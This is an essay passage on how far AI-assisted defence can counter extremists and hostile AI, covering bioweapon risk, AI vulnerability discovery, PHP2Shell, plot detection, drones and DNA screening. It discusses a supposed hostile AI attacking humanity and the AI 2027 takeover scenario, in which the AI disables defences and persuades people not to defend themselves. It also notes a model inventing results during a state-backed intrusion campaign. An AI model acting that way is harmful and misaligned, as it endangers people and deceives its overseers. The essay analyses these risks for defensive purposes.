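Bengio also doubts that a majority of good AIs would always win, because a hostile AI could choose an attack that is hard to defend against. His main example is biological weapons, which an attacker can prepare in secret and release while defenders still have no cure. He thinks human armies have rarely used them because they can spread back to the attacker's own side. That risk would not deter an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity, and it might do little to deter an apocalyptic movement like Aum Shinrikyo.

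### Technologies with no good defence

Bostrom describes a more general form of this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one.

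Bostrom asks what would have happened if, in the 1930s, physicists had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Most people would never have used one, but a few would have, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, and a few hundred of them could have destroyed hundreds of cities. He calls people who would cause such destruction even if they suffered greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual", and thinks they could plausibly make up more than one in a million people.

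One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. If each of them tried to destroy a city and defenders stopped 99 per cent of the attempts, about 80 cities would still be lost. Bostrom adds that a technology that is harder to use can be just as dangerous if a single success does enough damage. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one small nuclear bomb, but if the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions, one successful group would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

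An affordable defence would end such a danger, but for some weapons there may never be one. Bostrom thinks the only general protection against destruction by individuals and small groups would be extremely effective preventive policing. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones while AI analyses the recordings for signs of an attack. At about $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's income. The AI would protect people by monitoring everyone rather than by defeating the attacker's AI. Bostrom deliberately says little about the drawbacks of such surveillance, which he considers well known.

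He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nothing extremists are known to have done with AI comes close to his examples. Chatbots have advised Boko Haram members on weapons they already used, which armies and police forces have long experience countering. The hypothesis is a reason to doubt that richer defenders will always win, but not evidence that they are losing now.

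### Defences that do not depend on finding the attacker

Bostrom recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that defences are ready first. This strategy cannot help if destruction remains easier than defence no matter how far technology advances.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has more faith in defence. His *d/acc* (2025) argues for speeding up technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he says he would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves".

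Buterin's best example is airborne disease. He estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut transmission fourfold, telling people immediately when they are infected could cut it threefold, and strengthening the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold, enough to stop even measles, which each patient passes to roughly 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune. These are rough guesses, and the measures would do less if few people adopted them. If they cut transmission by factors of only 2, 1.5 and 1.2, the total reduction would be 3.6-fold. That would stop a disease that each patient normally passes to three others, but not measles.

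Cleaner air helps protect people from a disease no matter who released it, so defenders don't have to identify the attacker or have a better AI. Buterin also expects defenders to have the advantage in software in the long run, because developers with good AI tools could find the flaws in critical programs before releasing them.

Buterin was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone. He says defence would fail if that AI controlled all local security forces, could disable everyone's defences at once, or could persuade people that they didn't need to defend themselves. An extremist group is much less likely than a superintelligence to manage any of these.

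Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's creators, doubted that Buterin's defences would succeed. He thinks defenders whose AI was six months behind would probably lose (Kokotajlo 2025, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*). This argument favours the defenders against an extremist group, since the group usually has the older model.

Another of Kokotajlo's objections applies more directly to extremists. He agrees that it is better to protect potential victims where possible, but notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't give everyone body armour. They also can't protect everyone from the guns and bombs that extremists mostly use, so police and intelligence agencies still have to find the attackers. AI can help them only if it gives them information they can act on.

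In the same discussion, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky questioned whether people would build defences in time, even when they could. He asked why nobody had already made an AI to talk people out of psychosis brought on by chatbots. Buterin's *d/acc* suggests encouraging defensive work by making the owners of equipment legally liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A power company would then have a strong reason to pay for better security, though a public hospital in a poor country might not have the money.

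Bernardi and colleagues also recommend preparing for attacks that succeed. For attacks on infrastructure, they suggest backup power for hospitals, plans for restarting the electricity grid and compensation for victims. These measures reduce the damage when an attack succeeds, so defenders can save lives even if they don't stop every attack.

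## How well does AI defence work against real attacks?

AI has helped defenders most with software, because a company can find a flaw in its own product, fix it and send the fix to customers over the internet. AI is less reliable at picking out the few people who are planning violence, and it does little on its own to stop a bomb, a drone or a disease. Extremists mostly attack with guns and bombs, and seldom carry out the cyberattacks that AI defends against best.

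### Finding flaws before attackers do

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended, such as read private files or take over the computer. An exploit is a working method of using that mistake, and a patch is a change to the program that fixes the mistake. An AI model can read a program's code, guess where a vulnerability is and run the program to test the guess. Many copies can do this at once, so a defender with plenty of compute can search far more code than human specialists could.

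In October 2026 Microsoft released patches for more than 1,400 vulnerabilities on a single day (Krebs 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). Its previous record for a whole year was 1,261, in 2020. It fixed another 1,093 in November, which brought the year's total to over 5,100 (Krebs 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). A year earlier it was fixing about 100 a month. Microsoft credits AI with finding so many.

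It is harder to say how many attacks these patches prevented, because attackers use very few of the flaws that exist. By mid-October 2026, Microsoft had fixed over 4,000 flaws that year, but the American cybersecurity agency CISA had added only 26 Microsoft flaws to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Every patch also makes work for customers. Large organisations often test updates before installing them, in case they break something else, and Krebs reports that the huge batches are straining their security staff. Tyler Reguly of the security firm Fortra advises organisations to patch those 26 flaws first.

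The record is worse for open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected defenders access to its strongest models for finding flaws. The company also searches open-source programs with its own models and reports what it finds to the people who maintain them. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for the year to 2 November:

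| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without review | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck found even fewer fixes in the ledger that Anthropic publishes alongside these totals. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports his count of 217 flaws fixed and another 4,866 sent to maintainers but not marked as fixed. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) adds that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November, while the models found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws.

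Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains why the two counts of fixes differ. Anthropic's 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they replied to the report, while Garrity counted only entries with the status "fixed". The larger number is the better measure of protection, since a repair works even if the maintainers never replied. Neither number includes flaws that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found in their own products and repaired quietly, so the project may have done more good than either count shows. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the models, so both have a commercial interest in how people read the figures.

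Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws whose discovery he could credit to Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that the flaws are less dangerous than the company's publicity implied. It could also mean that defenders fixed some of them before attackers could use them.

### Why finding can outrun fixing

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list. By November, the share patched had doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number unpatched had tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported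 nothing more. The real backlog is somewhat smaller, since some of the unreviewed reports will turn out to be wrong.

A model can search for flaws continuously, but people still do much of the work of reproducing each problem, deciding whether it matters and writing a repair that doesn't break anything else. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and says it has not yet had time to report many of the flaws it has confirmed. To speed up reporting, it now sends some maintainers unreviewed findings at their request, which moves the checking from Anthropic's contractors to volunteers.

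Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault writes that 19 of the first 34 Stenberg examined were not vulnerabilities and that six were minor. The models also tend to overstate severity. According to an analysis cited by Cornelißen, Claude rated 91.5 per cent of its findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. Maintainers who receive many false alarms may be slow to open the next report.

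Careful checking helps. Cornelißen's own small project, which also uses AI, verifies each flaw and attaches proof before contacting anyone. By his own account, it has reported 120 flaws in 15 programs, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of them. This method limits how many flaws a team can report.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, if a defender finds 90 of 100 flaws and an attacker finds 10, the attacker can use about one. This assumes the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If it fixes only 12 per cent of its 90, or about 11, the attacker can use about nine of its ten, and the defender gains almost nothing from having a far better AI model.

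Users also have to install a patch before it protects them. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to learn what the patch repaired, so people who delay may be in more danger after its release than before. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, found in October that even flaws attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about three to seven months, so slow organisations could use up most of that lead just installing patches.

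### The PHP emergency

The programming language PHP runs about 70 per cent of websites. Researchers found several bugs in it in 2024 but saw no way to exploit them, so nobody fixed them. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes how a team from the security firm Calif used AI to build working exploits in 2026. The team told the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that maintains the language. Defenders then spent months preparing to get patches to the largest web-hosting companies before the public release on 21 October.

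Attackers still started early. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, which suggests that someone had stolen the details or found the flaws independently. Large-scale attempts began soon after the release. By the next day there had been millions, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026).

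Some attacks did succeed later that month. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) describes China-linked hackers who compromised 24 firewalls, the devices that control traffic into a network. In November, another flaw made the same line of attack possible again, according to *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026).

The predicted wave of mass break-ins had not come by the end of October. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry had faced a real emergency or overreacted. It is hard to tell, because a successful precaution and an unnecessary one can look the same afterwards. Whittaker credits the months of secret preparation, but also luck, since the flaws were difficult to exploit. He warns that many servers remain unpatched.

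The case supports the hope that defenders with AI can get to a flaw before attackers do. It also shows the danger of ignoring flaws that nobody can yet exploit. Leaving these bugs alone was reasonable in 2024, but two years later an AI-assisted team had turned them into a threat to most of the web. Reguly's advice to start with flaws already under attack makes sense for a busy security team, but some of the thousands of other flaws could become exploitable as models improve.

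AI-run attacks have had weaknesses. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 organisations. The model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, but only a few intrusions succeeded, and people had to check its results because it sometimes invented them. The campaigns seen so far exploited common mistakes, such as default passwords and old software. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that attacks by the models of the time were "noisy" and fairly easy to detect. Attacks by newer models may be harder to detect, but ordinary security work still stops many attacks.

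### Detecting propaganda

Companies share hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known propaganda and check uploads against them, which lets them find copies without passing the original around. Changing one pixel completely changes the simplest kind of hash, so companies also use "perceptual" hashes, which change only slightly when someone crops or compresses a file. ADF, a magazine on African security, quotes researchers who say hash-sharing has worked against images of child abuse and could work against terrorist material too.

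The attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 shows what such matching can do. The gunman broadcast part of it live on Facebook. The company said it removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the next 24 hours, including over 1.2 million that it blocked at upload. About 300,000 still got onto the site, partly because users had edited them. Facebook's software also missed the original broadcast, and no user reported it until 12 minutes after it ended.

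Classifiers can recognise new material that matches no stored hash. Developers train a classifier on thousands of labelled examples, and it scores each new post by how closely it resembles the extremist ones. The company chooses the score at which it will act. A lower threshold flags more propaganda but also more journalism, satire and religious discussion.

Mistakes of this kind can destroy evidence, because a film of an execution can be both propaganda for the killers and evidence against them. In 2020 Human Rights Watch checked the social media posts it had cited in its reports since 2007 and found that 11 per cent had disappeared. Some users may have deleted their own posts, but many of the missing items showed possible war crimes, and companies were by then removing much violent content automatically.

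### Finding plots

People preparing an attack may leave traces when they argue for violence online, raise or move money, buy materials, visit the target or tell someone what they intend. AI can search for each kind of trace, from unusual payments to a car that keeps passing the same building. In the European Union, sellers must report suspicious purchases of certain chemicals that people can use to make explosives, and software could help them spot orders that look normal individually but suspicious together. Investigators could also use AI to translate seized messages or find connections among thousands of phone records.

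Most of these traces also come from people doing nothing wrong, such as farmers buying fertiliser, migrants sending cash home and tourists photographing stations. Intelligence agencies keep their methods secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many plots AI has helped to uncover, or how many of those the police would have found anyway from an informant or a worried relative.

Because plotters are so rare, even a very accurate detector would mostly flag innocent people, as in the example of a chatbot service with 100 million users. The share of alarms that are correct is:

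correct share = d × r ÷ (d × r + f × (1 − r))

Here d is the proportion of plotters the detector catches, f is the proportion of innocent people it flags, and r is the proportion of plotters in the group it searches. In that example d is 0.99 and f is 0.001. The table shows how much better the same detector does on a small group of existing suspects.

| | 100 million accounts, 1,000 plotters | 1,000 existing suspects, 50 plotters |
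|---|---|---|
| Plotters flagged | 990 | About 50 |
| Innocent people flagged | About 100,000 | About 1 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 1% | 98% |

The same software is nearly useless as proof of guilt in the first group but very informative in the second, so detection works much better when the police already have another reason to look at someone. To make even half the alarms correct in the first group, developers would have to cut false alarms from one in 1,000 innocent people to about one in 100,000.

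Human reviewers can narrow the list. If each of the roughly 101,000 flagged accounts took half an hour to read, about 28 people could review them all in a year. Suppose they kept 90 per cent of the plotters on the list and dismissed 99 per cent of the innocent people. About 890 plotters and 1,000 innocent people would remain, so the police would still have to investigate before arresting anyone. But they would have fewer than 1,900 names to check out of 100 million accounts, which a national police force could manage.

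Review also matters because a wrongly flagged person may lose a bank account, miss a flight or find armed police at the door. These mistakes will probably affect some groups more than others, because classifiers tend to work worse in languages with few training examples, and because people who discuss Islam or armed conflict will resemble the extremists in the training data more often than people who discuss football. People who know that software reads every message may also avoid lawful political subjects. A government can make these harms worse by labelling its opponents extremists.

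A human reviewer can ask what a message meant, explain a decision and answer for it later. The European Union's AI Act comes close to requiring such review. It forbids authorities to use AI to predict that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits, but allows AI to support a human assessment already based on facts linked to criminal activity. Review protects people only if reviewers have time to check the software's alarms and reject the wrong ones. Reviewers who approve hundreds of alarms an hour add little protection.

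### Drones and bombs

A model can flag a suspicious-looking bag to a guard, but someone still has to clear the building and make the bag safe. The model also needs a camera or scanner in the right place. A better model can make this equipment more useful, but it cannot make up for missing equipment.

Defence against drones has three steps, and each has to work. Radar, radio receivers, cameras or microphones first have to detect the drone. A person or program then has to distinguish it from a bird or a friendly aircraft. Finally, the defenders have to stop it by jamming its control signal, shooting it down or hitting it with another drone. AI helps most with the second step, by sorting signals from several sensors and tracking many objects at once. It can also help aim a weapon. But even if the software spots a drone, jamming won't stop it if it flies without a radio link.

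In April 2024 Iran launched about 170 drones, along with missiles, towards Israel, and the Israeli military said none of the drones reached the country. Israel had several hours' warning, advanced aircraft and help from the United States and other countries. Three months earlier, one drone from an Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a small base in Jordan. Early American accounts suggested the defenders might have mistaken it for one of their own drones returning to base. Neither case shows how much difference AI made, but together they show that even the best-funded armed forces can protect one place well and another badly.

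Defenders who fire expensive missiles at cheap drones can also run out of missiles before the attackers run out of drones. Cheap interceptor drones may ease this problem, and AI guidance could make them easier for soldiers with little training to use. The interceptors would still have to be nearby and ready to fly.

### Pathogens

Defenders have a better chance of stopping a biological attack before anyone makes the pathogen. Many laboratories buy custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. A supplier that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Specialists then review doubtful cases. The supplier doesn't need to know which AI model the customer used, because it screens the DNA order itself.

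Researchers have already used AI to find a weakness in this defence and help repair it. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues used AI to design altered versions of harmful proteins, and found that screening programs missed many of them. Before publishing, they worked with the programs' makers on an update. The updated programs caught on average about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to keep their function. The researchers didn't make the proteins, so they could not say how many would have been harmful.

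Better screening software can't help if a supplier ignores it or doesn't screen. In a 2023 test by Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 36 of 38 suppliers filled orders that should have prompted questions. An extremist needs only one such supplier, so screening will have gaps as long as governments leave it voluntary.

Screening matters less if novices can't do the laboratory work. The research organisation Active Site tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, and gave them several weeks to complete a set of tasks relevant to work with viruses. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

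People with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, meaning AI hindered people, to 2.62. So few people completed the sequence that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

A computer-based trial had a much more worrying result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and other organisations, novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on difficult biology problems as those with only the internet.

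The two results are compatible, because a novice who gets an answer from a model still has to handle cells and liquids well enough to use it. Aum Shinrikyo's scientists struggled with that kind of practical skill. The laboratory trial is better evidence of what a novice could physically do, but it took place in the summer of 2025. Models have become much more capable since then, so today's models may help novices more than the ones in the trial did.

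If someone released a new disease, AI could help scientists design a vaccine, but design is a small part of the delay. In January 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators first authorised it eleven months later, after human trials, and most of the world then waited longer for doses, so using AI to speed up the design would have saved at most two days.

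### Who has these defences

A large software company has nearly everything AI defence requires. It owns the code, employs people who can repair it and can send an update to hundreds of millions of machines. It may also get the best models early. In October 2026 Anthropic reorganised defenders' access to its bug-hunting AI into three tiers, which should bring in more defenders. But specialists quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* think repairs remain the bottleneck.

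Even within software, the distribution is very uneven. The PHP Foundation, whose language runs most of the web, has one full-time staff member, its director told Reuters. Whittaker notes that bug reports are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same, and that large technology companies don't pay their share for software they depend on. Paying for a few more maintainers might protect more websites than building a better model for finding bugs.

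Soldiers at army bases in northeast Nigeria face raids, roadside bombs and now drones. In December 2024, Boko Haram's ISWAP faction reportedly attacked a base at Wajiroko with four drones carrying grenades and wounded five soldiers. To protect themselves, the soldiers needed equipment to detect and stop drones, electricity to run it and people trained to use it at night, none of which a software update could have provided.

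The Nigerian military responded in January 2025 by banning unauthorised drones across the northeast. The ban costs little and lets soldiers treat any unfamiliar drone as hostile, but it also affects aid organisations and farmers, and a group that smuggles weapons will ignore it.

AI could still help the base by translating intercepted messages from Kanuri, searching hours of aerial video for motorcycles moving in a column, or combining reports from several villages into one warning. But ADF reports that half of the 50 law enforcement agencies surveyed by Interpol and a UN research institute described their AI expertise as "rudimentary", and only a fifth called it "advanced". Boko Haram's factions had foreign trainers and specialist units for chatbots by then, so some of the forces facing such groups may know less about the tools than their opponents.

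Countries that rely on foreign models can also lose them without warning, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski see this as a growing danger to national cyber defence, although they note that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. An open-weight model on a local computer would avoid the problem and could work without an internet connection. If it warned of an attack at night, the soldiers would still need a helicopter to reach them before the raid ended.
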